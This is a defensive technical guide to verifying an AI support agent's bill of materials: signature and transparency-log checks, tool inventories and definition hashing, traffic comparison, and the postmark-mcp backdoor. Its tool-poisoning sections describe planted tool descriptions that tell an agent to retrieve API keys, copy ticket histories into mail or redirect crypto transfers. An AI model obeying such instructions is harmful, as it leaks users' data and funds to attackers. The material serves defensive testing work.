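The project has added its own tests, but an operator may run an old version or change the settings. The tester should therefore repeat the attack on the retailer's setup, which must reject a bundle with a genuine but unrelated log entry.

GitHub's instructions for reproducing the 2026 flaw do this by signing one file twice and copying the log entry from the second bundle into the first. The file is the same both times, so the hash in the swapped entry is correct, while the signature and the short-lived key are not. The 2022 instructions used two different files, which makes all three values wrong. That is an easier test to pass, since a verifier that compares only one of the three will still refuse the bundle. Using a long-lived key gives two further cases:

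| Source of the swapped entry | Values that no longer match |
|---|---|
| Another file, signed with another key | Hash, signature and key |
| Another file, signed with the same key | Hash and signature |
| The same file, signed with another key | Signature and key |
| The same file, signed again with the same key | Signature only |

The second row resembles a realistic attack in which a thief with the supplier's long-lived key attaches the log entry of a genuine earlier release. A verifier that compared only the keys would accept it. The last row requires an algorithm that produces a different signature each time it signs the same data, as the commonly used ECDSA normally does.

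The tester first confirms that the unaltered bundles pass, then tries each swap. The tester also corrupts an entry, because the 2022 advisory describes a related fault in which cosign fetched an invalid entry from the log, stopped checking and reported success. The same tests apply to the model-signing library, which is built on Sigstore's Python client rather than cosign, so updating cosign does not affect it.

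### Rekor's two versions

In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log, version 2, that would gradually replace version 1. Sigstore now says the public service will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", although version 2 is running in production for anyone who chooses it. Version 2 requires changes to client software, and the move to signature algorithms that resist quantum computers will require more, so Sigstore wants to avoid disrupting users before it has to. Version 1 is in maintenance mode.

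A tester may therefore meet either version, and they differ in ways that affect the checks.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use on the public service | Default | By choice |
| Address | One fixed address | A new address for each log, usually every year |
| Trusted time | Signed by the log | Signed by a separate timestamp service |
| Search | By public key or artifact | No search index |
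| Inclusion proof | Available from the log on request | Returned at upload, for the signer to keep |

Older releases of cosign cannot read version 2 proofs, so the tester should rule out an outdated tool before reporting a failure.

According to the October announcement, witnessing would follow soon. Sigstore's *Releases* lists it as enabled in version 2.0.1 of the log software, from November 2025, but a log running that software may still lack witnesses. For a given bundle, the tester can look for witness signatures on its checkpoint and check that the verifier requires them. For version 1, outside parties can run OmniWitness, a program that follows many public logs, including Rekor.

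### Monitoring an identity

Sigstore's tool for watching the log is rekor-monitor. It checks that the log is consistent with a saved checkpoint and reports new entries by chosen identities or keys, as Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* explains. A supplier can run it every hour on GitHub and receive alerts by email. Trail of Bits later added support for version 2, but in December 2025 it still described a hosted service for subscribing to alerts as a next step.

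Monitoring version 1 is harder than these instructions suggest. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why the company's AICR software project moved to version 2. AICR's build workflow signs without a fixed key or email address, and the search index in version 1 cannot look up such an identity. The project would have had to read every entry in the public log, and at the speed it measured, reading one day's entries would take about 50 days. Version 2 serves entries in batches of 256, which makes reading about a hundred times faster, so a single process can keep up.

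The move leaves a gap if the project monitors only version 2. NVIDIA's verification command accepts entries from both versions, so someone who stole the project's identity could log a malicious release in version 1, where the project cannot keep up with new entries. To close the gap, verifiers would have to reject version 1 entries for releases made after the move.

For a one-off search, the tester can use the copy of Rekor that Sigstore published in August 2025 as a public dataset on BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The copy is easier to query than the log itself. The tester can confirm any entry found there against the log, but an empty result shows that the log has no matching entry only if the copy is complete and up to date.

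### Private logs and offline checks

Some suppliers will run their own log so that competitors can't see when they sign releases. Petrov (2026), who set up private versions of Sigstore's services, describes collecting their keys and certificates in a trusted-root file for cosign. That file determines which log the retailer's verifier trusts. If it arrives in the same download as the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the file too. Retailers who pass cosign a trusted-root file should also check which version of cosign they are running, because using such a file is one of the conditions for CVE-2026-22703.

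With a private log, the supplier is both the signer and the operator, so a dishonest supplier can create a separate tree with a different history for each customer. The log still protects an honest supplier against a thief who has its signing key but does not control the log. Red Hat sells software for running such logs. Its *New features and enhancements* describes a monitor that runs beside the log to make up for an "earlier lack of active verification", but an intruder who takes over the whole deployment could disable the monitor. The retailer gets better protection by saving checkpoints on its own machines and asking for a consistency proof at each audit, or by requiring an outside witness.

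The first four checks work without a network connection if the bundle contains the proof and the trusted time, so testers can run them on servers with no internet access or when the log is down. Sigstore's *Rekor* gives a 99.5% availability target for the public service, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month (0.005 × 720 hours). Some older bundles contain only the log's signed timestamp, which amounts to a promise that the entry is in the log. The tester then has to go online to request an inclusion proof, and the log's failure to produce one is evidence against it.

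An offline check cannot detect anything that happened after the supplier made the bundle, so it will pass even if a thief has since added many entries to the log. The retailer can run the first four checks offline every time the agent starts, and use a connected machine to search the log for other entries once a day.

### When there is no entry

A missing entry does not by itself show that a signature is forged. Publishers who sign models with an ordinary key or a company certificate often don't use a log. The entry may also be in a private log, or in last year's log at a different address. According to NVIDIA, signing software whose saved settings are out of date can fall back from version 2 of the log to version 1 with only a warning, so a tester who searches only version 2 will not find the entry.

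How the tester should treat an absent log entry depends on what the supplier promised. If the contract says the supplier logs every release in the public Rekor log, and the tester has searched both versions of that log, the entry counts as missing and the retailer should not deploy the file until the supplier explains why. If the supplier uses a private log that the tester cannot read, and the bundle contains no proof, the claim is unverifiable. If the supplier never promised an entry, no claim has failed, but the supplier has no public record in which it could notice the use of a stolen key. Before the first delivery, the retailer should settle which log the supplier will use, because otherwise it may be unable to tell a thief's excuse for a missing entry from an honest supplier's explanation.

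## Listing the tools an agent can call

Signatures and log entries cover files that a supplier has released, but an agent can gain a tool without any new release. An employee of the retailer can connect the support agent to another tool server by adding a few lines to a configuration file. The operator of a remote server can add a tool, or rewrite the description of an existing one, without changing anything on the retailer's machine. In both cases, the model, adapter and other declared files keep their hashes and signatures, but the agent can now do something new, such as pay out money with a refund tool.

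Unlisted servers seem to be common, at least among programmers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor found that some of those servers were missing from the companies' central inventories.

### Four ways to list the tools

Asking the agent which tools it has gives the weakest evidence. It takes a minute and may turn up a tool that nobody had mentioned. The answer is probably more reliable than a model's answer about its own size, because the model receives the tool descriptions in its input. But the model generates this answer like any other text, so it can omit a tool or make one up, and a system prompt can instruct it not to disclose some tools.

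Configuration files are better evidence because they show which servers the agent's program will start or contact. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex, VS Code and Cursor read these files from the user's profile. Many programs also read a file inside each project, such as `.mcp.json` or `.vscode/mcp.json`. Canale and Soulis's Windows detector reads only the profile files, so it misses servers listed only in a project file. A tester should search both places for every account that can run the agent.

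These files normally list servers, but not the tools each server currently offers. They can also be out of date. The workstation where Canale and Soulis ran their tests still had folders from three uninstalled AI products.

The tester gets the tools themselves by sending each server `tools/list`, the same request the agent uses. The reply contains each tool's name, description and input format, known as its input schema. Long lists can arrive in pages, so the tester has to keep requesting pages until there are none left. This method misses servers the tester doesn't know about and tools built into the agent's own program. It also requires permission to connect.

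*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) measured how much a stranger can see without that permission. The study tried 179 remote servers, including all 29 in the official MCP registry and 150 from three popularity bands in Smithery, a commercial registry. It distinguished three levels of access: the registry's catalogue entry, the tool list after connecting, and a scan of that list for hidden instructions.

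| Outcome | Servers |
|---|---|
| Did not accept a connection | 103 |
| Required a login before showing any tools | 63 |
| Failed after accepting a connection | 6 |
| Showed their tools to anyone | 7 |

For 63 of the 76 reachable servers, or 83%, a stranger could therefore read only the catalogue entry. The seven open servers offered between 0 and 13 tools each. The scanner found nothing suspicious in them, but seven servers are too few to show how common hidden instructions are. Sohail dates the measurement to June 2025, so the shares may have changed since then. The retailer can give its tester the agent's own login details, which a stranger lacks. For a remote server, the contract should allow the tester to use them.

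The strongest evidence comes from a proxy, a program that relays and records messages between the agent and a tool server. It captures the tool list the agent received and every call the agent made, with the values it supplied. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy that can also block calls. That proxy handles only one local server, so the support agent would need two copies.

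A recorded call proves that the agent can use that tool. To record a call to each declared tool, the tester sends the agent requests that need it, such as a complaint that requires a new ticket. The proxy also misses servers that the agent reaches by another route and built-in tools, such as a function that runs shell commands. To find built-in tools, the tester can record the model's input, which normally includes a description of every tool the model may choose. The support agent's model runs on the retailer's machine, so the retailer can record this input without the supplier's help.

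### Combining the lists

Because each method misses different tools, the tester compares the AIBOM with the union of what they find:

*O* = *F* ∪ *L* ∪ *P*,

where *F* contains the servers named in configuration files, *L* the tools that the servers list, and *P* the tools that appear in the proxy's records or in the model's input. The agent's own answer stays out of the union until another method confirms it, since the model may have invented a tool. The report should also say which method found each item. A tool that appears in *P* but not in *L*, for instance, may be built in, or may come from a server that the tester has not yet queried.

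Canale and Soulis tested a similar combination for finding unapproved agents on Windows computers. Their detector checks running processes, network connections, configuration, installed software and traces of past execution. It finds agents and MCP servers but does not list their tools, so its results are relevant only to whether a tester can find all the servers to query.

They ran 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components (including a standalone MCP server) and nine harmless workloads, five times each on one workstation. No single kind of evidence found everything, but the combined evidence found every agent in at least three of the five runs and the three other components in all five, with no false alarms on the harmless workloads. Two simpler rules, which looked only for programs that held an encrypted connection and ran shell commands, each flagged four of the nine harmless workloads.

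These results overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because Canale and Soulis had already corrected two faults that the same tests had revealed, and they scanned within seconds of starting each agent. When they scanned at random moments for an agent with an intermittent connection, they found it in only 15 of 40 scans. If scans were independent, five of them would have a 1 − (25/40)⁵ ≈ 90% chance of finding it at least once. A tester looking for servers that start only when the agent needs them should therefore also scan repeatedly. The detector missed an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the same computer, so each virtual machine needs its own scan.

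### Hashing each tool's definition

The check needs to compare the tools' descriptions as well as their names, because the model reads the descriptions to decide when and how to call each tool. Somebody who controls a description can put instructions to the model in it, an attack known as tool poisoning. In a "rug pull", the server provides a harmless description, then changes it after gaining users' trust. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, give the example of a weather tool whose description changes after the third call. The new description contains instructions to read the system's configuration file and retrieve API keys, but comparing names would miss the change because the tool's name stays the same.

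For each tool, the tester therefore computes

*h* = SHA-256(name, description, input schema).

The same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash. To prevent false mismatches, the tester and the supplier both have to sort the fields and remove optional spaces before hashing. The hash should cover the whole schema, including its notes on individual inputs, because an attacker can hide instructions in those notes too. The tester also keeps the full text, since the hash doesn't show what changed.

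One listing shows what a server offered to one account at one moment. The tester should repeat the listing after calling each tool several times, some days later, and after every server update. The weather tool, for example, would pass a check at start-up but fail one after the third call.

The AIBOM should match the tools listed under the support agent's own account, because a server can offer more tools to an administrator than to an ordinary user. If an administrator's account shows an extra tool, the agent can't call it now but could if its permissions changed. A dishonest server might also recognise the tester's program and send it a list with nothing suspicious in it. Comparing that list with the one the agent received, which is in the proxy's records, would expose this.

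A changed description counts as a mismatch even if the tool has the same name and the change looks harmless. The tester reads the old and new texts to decide how urgent the finding is. If the AIBOM lists only tool names, the retailer can save the hashes when it accepts the system and use them as the baseline.

Sohail suggests that registries publish a hash of each server's tool definitions, and that servers submit every version of those definitions to a transparency log. The retailer could then check the log to see whether a server had shown it an unpublished definition. Sohail presents both as unvalidated design ideas.

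### What a tool does behind its description

A matching hash shows that the server still gives the same description, but that description may be false. Yan points out that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description fully describe its effects. A server can also carry out an attack without changing any description. Bühler and colleagues show a Google Maps server whose descriptions are innocuous but whose code replaces Google's address with an attacker's. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a compromised Postmark mail server that added a BCC recipient to outgoing email.

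Even ordinary descriptions can be hard to interpret. Yan's proxy uses a language model to label each tool by its possible consequences, such as reading, sending, deleting or spending, so that users can set one rule for each kind of consequence. The model receives only the tool's name, description and input schema. Three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen from 538 on 36 servers to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Yan used 20 of the 120 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test them.

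The model's action labels matched the human labels exactly for 69.0% of the 100 test tools. It got the main action right for 90.0%, sometimes missing or adding a secondary one. Yan then simulated a rule that forbids one kind of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the share of missed tools only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them changed between runs. The labels for ten clear tools never changed.

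The people who labelled the tools also worked from the descriptions alone. The figures therefore measure how well a model agrees with human readers, not how well either can tell what a tool does. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, which would probably produce more errors. A tester can use such labels to choose which tools to examine first, but a description alone is not enough evidence to certify a tool as read-only.

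Reading the server's code gives better evidence, as does calling the tool in a test account and watching which files it opens and where it sends data. Another approach is to limit what the server can reach. In AgentBound, each server comes with a manifest of the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The server runs in a container that blocks everything else, and the user narrows each permission to particular folders or addresses. The tester can then check the manifest by using the server inside the container. If the server works normally, it needs nothing outside its manifest, at least for the functions the tester tried.

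Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, but from a small sample. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and 74% of them did not reply. The reported percentages correspond to 17 manifests accepted, four rejected and four still under discussion. The accuracy figure leaves out the four under discussion (17 ÷ 21). Developers who replied may also differ from those who did not.

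Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched these on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%). That figure is also generous, because most servers need only a few capabilities and a blank manifest would get many entries right. Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 were identical to the handwritten ones. Most of the differences were capabilities that the generator had left out, which in an AIBOM would be undeclared access.

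In the researchers' attack tests, the container stopped the Google Maps server from contacting the attacker's address. It could not stop a time server whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool, because every step used access that the manifests allowed. The support agent's mail server has the same weakness, because sending an extra copy of a message uses the same mail API as sending the original.

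### Two proposals for an agent's bill of materials

Two proposals with nearly identical names are meant to fill a gap in the G7 guidance about what each tool can do. One is the Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM) in Chu's survey. The other is AgBOM, which OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes as an extension of existing formats.

| | Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM) | AgBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Concept | CycloneDX version in draft; SPDX and SWID versions seeking contributors |
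| Tool fields | Name, version, hash, permissions, signature, date of last audit | Name, description, "scheme", endpoint |
| MCP server fields | Same as for tools | Protocol version, capabilities, server information |
| System prompt | Hash and origin | No separate entry |
| Updates | No rule given | When a component appears, disappears or changes |

Chu presents no tool that generates an ABOM, although the survey's supplementary material includes a schema, a validator and 12 unit tests. The schema's permissions field is valuable because it lists what a tool may do in terms that a tester can try to disprove, such as "read:/data". The hash field is less precise because it can cover either the tool's program file or its manifest, and the retailer has no program file to hash for a remote server. Chu recommends checking hashes when the agent starts, but acknowledges that later changes to descriptions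 remain a risk.

AgBOM includes the text of each tool's description, so the tester can hash it and see exactly what changed. But the draft still lacks detail. The example in OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* lists two tools with their descriptions, but it gives an endpoint and access scope for only one and no input schema for either.

AgBOM's automatic updates could also defeat the test. If the inventory adds each new tool as soon as the agent discovers it, the tester will never find an undeclared tool. The retailer should keep the signed version it accepted and compare the running system with that. The automatically updated version is still useful as a record of when each change happened.

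Suppliers can record tool details without waiting for either proposal. OWASP's example stores tool descriptions as custom properties in a CycloneDX 1.6 file, and a supplier could add a definition hash and permissions the same way.

### The support agent's eight tools

Suppose the support agent's supplier did this for all seven declared tools. The tester searches the configuration files and finds only the two declared servers. When asked, the agent names the seven declared tools. But when the tester queries the two servers under the agent's own account, they list eight tools, and the proxy's records show that the agent received the same eight.

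| Tools | Server | Declared? | Definition hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, read, open and update a ticket | Tickets | Yes | All four match | Four passed |
| Export tickets | Tickets | No | No declared hash | Undeclared |
| Search and read mail | Mail | Yes | Both match | Two passed |
| Send mail | Mail | Yes | Different | Mismatched |

Six of the seven tool claims pass and one fails. A tester who compared only names would have passed all seven.

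The proxy shows no calls to the export tool during the test, but the agent could still call it if a customer's message led it to. The ticket server's developer confirms that a recent update added the tool. The retailer disables it for the agent's account because the agent doesn't need bulk exports to answer customers.

The mail tool is more urgent because its new description contains an extra sentence, an instruction to include the customer's full ticket history in every message. The retailer disconnects the mail server until it knows who added the sentence, and checks the mail the agent has sent since the last matching listing. If the server's operator restores the old text, the hash will match again, but the tester should still send several messages from a test account, read what arrives, and list the tools once more.

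## Comparing declared network destinations with observed traffic

The retailer can check the four destinations that the support agent's supplier declared against the agent's outgoing traffic, which has to cross the retailer's network. Listing a server's tools doesn't show where the server sends data.

The tester works on a copy of the agent's machine, with invented customers and test accounts. The retailer disconnected the mail server after finding the altered tool description, but the tester can run it on the copy without exposing anyone's real mail.

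### Writing down the expected connections

The tester turns each entry in the AIBOM's services section into a row that is specific enough for the traffic to contradict it.

| Destination | Process that should connect | Port and protocol | Data flow | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding API | Agent program | 443, HTTPS | Both ways | Customers' questions out, lists of numbers back |
| Mail API | Mail server | 443, HTTPS | Both ways | Customers' mail |
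| Ticket service | Ticket server | 443, HTTPS | Both ways | Ticket text |
| Log collector | Agent program | 6514, encrypted syslog | Outbound only | Errors and timings, no customer data |

The supplier may have to provide the second column, which lists the program expected to make each connection, as a separate document. The column is worth requesting because a connection to the mail API directly from the agent program, instead of through the mail server, would be a mismatch even though the destination is on the list.

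The tester judges whether a connection is "outbound only" by how much data comes back, because almost every connection carries packets in both directions, if only to acknowledge receipt. A log collector that returns a few bytes per message fits the declaration, but one that returns a megabyte does not. *AudAgent* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing agents' data flows with privacy policies, also separates what an agent sends to third parties from what it receives. It focuses more on the sent data, because users may lose control of their information when it is sent. Received data also matters because text from outside can change what a language model does next.

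The machine will also contact servers unrelated to the agent, such as those that look up host names, set the clock or update the operating system. The tester and the supplier should agree beforehand whether the list has to include these servers.

### Recording at the boundary and on the machine

The tester needs two recordings. One comes from the network boundary (the router or firewall through which traffic leaves) and covers every connection from the machine. The other comes from the machine and shows which process opened each connection. The tester matches connections across the two by time, address and port number.

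The tester can also compare the recording made on the machine with the one made at the network boundary. If a connection appears only in the boundary recording, the recorder on the machine missed it or somebody has tampered with the machine. If it appears only in the machine's recording, it stayed inside the retailer's network or left by a route that the boundary recorder does not cover, and the tester has to find out which.

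Knowing the process matters because a destination's name may reveal little about its purpose. Canale and Soulis point out that agents also reach models through aggregators, which resell many models behind one API, and through relays, which offer a provider's API under another domain. A connection to an aggregator doesn't identify the model, and a relay's domain may not look like an AI service. Network evidence can also be a large part of the available evidence. In Canale and Soulis's tests, the coding agent Claude Code left traces in all six places they looked, but a short home-made Python agent left only two traces, a connection and a shell (a program that runs commands).

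A tester can run a single MCP server in a sandbox. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) runs servers in containers and logs their web requests to outside services. The scanner described in *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) calls a server's tools and records the host and port of any connection the sandbox refuses, but only if the operator has turned on a network monitor or a system-level network policy. Otherwise, it detects a connection only if the request appears in the server's output. Refusing connections keeps test data from leaving the sandbox, but it also prevents whatever the program would have done next, so the tester should repeat the test with connections allowed.

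### Matching names, addresses and redirects

The AIBOM gives host names, but packets carry numerical addresses. One name can have many addresses, which may change within minutes, and thousands of unrelated names can share one address at a large hosting company. The tester therefore records the machine's name lookups during the test and uses them to label each connection. Most encrypted connections also begin with the server's name in readable form, so the tester can get the name from there too. Both methods are much more reliable than looking up the owner of an address a week later.

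A redirect can send the agent from a declared address to another host, such as a storage provider that holds the requested file. If the list omits that host, it is undeclared, but the tester should record the whole redirect chain to show why the agent connected there.

The tester also has to choose whether to match full host names or only registered domains. In *OVRseen*, a study of virtual-reality apps, Trimananda, Le and colleagues (2021) counted 158 full host names but only 92 registered domains. A browser assistant in a later study contacted the analytics company Mixpanel under two host names, which count as two findings if the tester matches by host but one if the tester matches by domain. Matching by domain avoids reporting harmless differences, but it is too loose for cloud platforms, where any customer can get a host under the platform's domain.

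### Four declared destinations and six observed

The tester restarts the support agent, runs 300 invented customer conversations over several days and finds six destinations. In the notation for the four adverse results, *D* contains four items and *O* contains six, with three in common. The two set differences are therefore

undeclared: |*O* \ *D*| = 6 − 3 = 3

missing: |*D* \ *O*| = 4 − 3 = 1.

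| Destination | Declared? | Process | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding API | Yes | Agent program | Most conversations | Passed |
| Mail API | Yes | Mail server | Start-up and each mail | Passed |
| Ticket service | Yes | Ticket server | Most conversations | Passed |
| Log collector | Yes | None | Never | Missing |
| Model hub | No | Serving process | Each start-up | Undeclared |
| Telemetry service | No | Agent program | Once an hour | Undeclared |
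| Unexplained host | No | Ticket server | One conversation | Undeclared |

The model hub is a public registry like Hugging Face. The serving process contacts it within seconds of each start, which suggests that a library is checking for a newer version of the model. The tester finds the setting that controls this check, turns it off, restarts the service and confirms that the connection is gone. A program that checks for updates may also download them, and the new files would not match the hashes in the AIBOM, so the tester should hash the files again after a start with the check enabled. If the record of processes shows that the connection came from the tester's own script for downloading reference files, the finding is a false alarm.

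The connection's hourly timing is typical of telemetry, the usage statistics that many libraries send to their developers. The tester searches the installed packages for the host's name to find the library, then decrypts the traffic in a test to see what it contains. If it contains only harmless data, such as a library version and an error count, the supplier can add the host to the list, but customer text would be a serious leak. In either case, the retailer can turn telemetry off and check that the connections stop.

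To investigate the unexplained host, the tester first checks the proxy's record for the tool the agent had called just before the connection, and the input it used. Repeating that call may reproduce the connection. The tester also checks the name lookup, the host's certificate and the owner of the address, and searches the ticket server's code for the host's name. A recent update added an undeclared export tool to this server, so the tester calls that tool too. If none of this explains the connection, the retailer blocks the host, keeps the recordings and asks the ticket server's developer for an explanation. Until one arrives, the retailer should treat the ticket server as possibly compromised.

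An unexpected destination can be harmless. In the study of browser assistants, the extension ChatGPT for Google contacted the domain of another assistant, Monica, but only to load a logo and other images.

For the log collector, the tester first forces an error so that the agent has something to log. In the example, the agent still makes no connection, and the collector's address is blank in its configuration file. The collector is therefore missing, and the retailer has been running the agent without the logs it thought it was collecting. If the collector had only been down, reporting it as missing would have been a false alarm, so the tester also looks for failed connection attempts and name lookups, which show that the agent tried to reach the destination. Outages are common for some kinds of server. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested MCP servers on the public internet, found that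 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) had become unreachable about three days later.

### Triggering the behaviour that uses each destination

A destination appears in the recording only if the agent does something that uses it. If the tester had started recording after the agent was running, a test of ordinary conversations would have missed the model hub.

| Behaviour | How to trigger it | What it may reveal |
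|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Start recording, empty the caches, then start the agent | Model downloads, version and licence checks |
| Tool calls | Call every tool with every optional input | Services that only one tool uses |
| Errors | Block each declared service in turn, enter a wrong password, send a malformed message | Backup servers, crash reports |
| Updates | Record while the update installs, then repeat the other tests | New libraries and changed addresses |
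| Idle periods | Leave the agent running over a weekend and the end of a month | Scheduled reports and clean-up jobs |

Caches should be empty before the test, because a program that already has a file may not download it again. Automated scanners may not call every tool. The scanner in *MCP-SandboxScan* calls only tools that it considers non-destructive, and stops when it reaches a limit on calls or time. It would miss a destination that only a deletion tool uses, so the tester should call such tools by hand in a test account. The report should state which tools and behaviours the test covered, because a finding of "no undeclared destinations" applies only to those.

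Repeating the test after every update is realistic if a script does it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) ran 1,911 releases of five coding agents, each once in a fresh container with an empty working folder, to capture the request each sent to its model. Three of the agents needed special handling because they may first send the user's prompt to a helper model. One prompt can therefore lead to requests to two models, and the AIBOM should list both if they are at different addresses. The study was about the agents' instructions, but the same set-up could also record their network destinations. A single run per release would miss anything that happens only occasionally.

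### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer turns off the update check and the telemetry and restores the ticket server's previous version. The tester then runs 300 more conversations and sees no undeclared contact. The true rate of undeclared contact could still be above zero, and the formula for sampling blocks of a quantized model also gives a plausible upper limit for it.

If each of *n* independent runs has a probability *p* of producing an undeclared contact, the tester looks for the largest *p* at which the chance of seeing none is still 5%:

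(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* runs produce no undeclared contacts, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. For 300 runs, the limit is 1%. If the retailer handles 2,000 conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 20 undeclared contacts a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an undeclared contact.

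The formula also shows that the tester can't yet credit the old version of the ticket server with solving the problem. The unexplained host had appeared once in the first 300 conversations. If its true rate is one in 300 and the change of version did nothing, the chance of seeing no contact in another 300 runs is

(299/300)^300 ≈ 37%.

The tester would need about 900 runs without a contact to bring that chance down to 5%.

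All of this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions fail easily. If the agent sends a report only on the first day of each month, no number of runs in the second week will trigger it. If behaviour varies from day to day, 300 runs spread over ten days count as only ten observations. By the formula, undeclared contacts could then still occur on up to 26% of days (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), however many runs the tester does each day.

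Inputs cause the same problem. If the contact happens only when a message has an attachment and none of the test messages has one, the test can't find it. Drawing the test messages at random from real ones, after removing personal details, makes the 1% limit apply to the retailer's mix of customers. Random sampling still doesn't cover rare or deliberately chosen inputs. A program written to misbehave on one particular phrase can pass any number of random tests. For a component whose supplier the retailer distrusts, reading the code is therefore a better use of time than more runs.

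### How often declarations and traffic have differed

No published study appears to compare AIBOMs with network traffic. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compared traffic with privacy policies or app store disclosures.

Trimananda and colleagues selected 150 popular apps for the Quest 2 headset, tested them in March and April 2021, and could decrypt the traffic of 140. Their software labelled each packet with the app that sent it. They described each flow by app, data type and destination, similar to a row in the table of expected connections. They found 1,135 flows, about 70% of which were missing from the app's privacy policy or inconsistent with it, and 38 apps had no policy.

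When the team also counted the policies of the headset's platform and of third parties whose code the apps used, 74% of the flows became consistent, although the traffic itself had not changed. A supplier could similarly argue that a library's telemetry is described in the library's own documentation. This is a weak defence for an AIBOM, because the retailer relies on having the whole list in one place. But it shows that a rate of undeclared traffic means little unless the report defines what counts as a declaration.

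The team used each app by hand for seven minutes, dividing the time between menus and play. An app that contacts a server once an hour has about a 12% chance (7 ÷ 60) of doing so in a seven-minute window, so the study probably missed some destinations. Lists of known trackers identified only 36% of the cases in which apps exposed data to tracking and analytics services. A tester should therefore compare traffic with the declared list, and use lists of known trackers only to help explain any undeclared destinations.

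Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used similar methods to study ten popular AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions. They tested each on 20 websites, half of them private spaces such as a health portal and an email account. For each of the 200 experiments, they started a new browser profile and decrypted the traffic with a proxy. Requests from an extension's background process carry its identifier, which let the researchers tell them apart from the web pages' traffic.

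Five of the ten assistants sent data to analytics services. Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, while Sider, Merlin and TinaMind sent chat or user identifiers to Google. Merlin also sent Google Analytics the user's questions word for word, so a tester cannot assume that telemetry contains only statistics.

The data the assistants collected often differed from what their store pages disclosed. Perplexity declared that it collected no data, but its extension sent the addresses of summarised pages to the company's server. Merlin disclosed that it collected personal information and location but did not disclose website content, and the researchers saw it collect whole pages and a social security number typed into a tax form. Comparing destinations alone would not have flagged Perplexity's traffic, because an extension is expected to connect to its developer's own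 server.

*Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports similar figures from two earlier audits of GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services through "Actions". Only 5.8% of Actions disclosed their data collection in their privacy policy. For more than 37% of GPTs, the auditors could not find a disclosure that matched what the GPT transmitted.

These rates show that undeclared flows are common enough to be worth looking for when nobody has compared the declaration with the traffic. They don't predict how often an AIBOM will be wrong, because the studies covered consumer products, most of them free or cheap, and a privacy policy is less specific than a list of hosts and ports.

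### What a list of connections cannot show

Because the traffic is encrypted, the tester can see the host, the time and the amount of data, but not whether the log collector receives customers' names. A decrypting proxy can show this in a test, as it did for the browser assistants, but only if the program accepts the proxy's certificate. Many programs don't, and Trimananda and colleagues had to repackage the headset apps with extra code to get around this. Doing so in an AIBOM test would defeat part of the purpose, because the modified program would no longer match the declared hash. It is better to ask the supplier for a setting that makes the program accept the retailer's proxy.

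Many services share hosts, so a connection to a storage provider doesn't show which customer's account receives the data. The tester can report that the destination matches, but not that the data went to the declared recipient.

A declared service can also pass the data on. Nine of the ten browser assistants sent the user's question to the developer's own server, which typically forwarded it to the company that runs the model. Vekaria and colleagues could see the name of the chosen model in the decrypted requests, but they could not observe the onward connection because it started on a machine they did not control. The support agent's embedding API could forward customers' questions in the same way. OWASP CycloneDX lets a supplier record that one service depends on another, so the AIBOM can name the onward recipients. The retailer cannot check that entry from its own network, and verifying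 it would require the provider to open its systems to an auditor.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported the first malicious MCP server it knew of in real use, which was the mail server from Chu's survey. The server was an npm package called postmark-mcp that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Postmark was not involved. According to Koi, the package's developer had copied Postmark's genuine code and published it under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's own address in the Bcc field of outgoing email.

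Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the full code of a later version, 1.0.18. The added line is part of the message that the server passes to Postmark's client library, which sends the message to Postmark. Nagele explained in a post for Postmark that client libraries include the Bcc field in the data they send to the company's servers. The copies therefore travelled through the declared mail service, and Postmark's servers delivered them to the developer.

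A victim's network traffic would have shown the same connection to the mail API before and after the change, with each message slightly longer, so both versions would have passed a comparison of destinations. For the same reason, blocking the developer's domain at the network boundary, as Snyk advised, would not by itself have stopped the copies.

Checking the tool list would probably have missed the change too. Snyk found no other notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so the tool's name and input schema, and therefore the hash of its definition, should have stayed the same. AgentBound's container would not have stopped the copies either.

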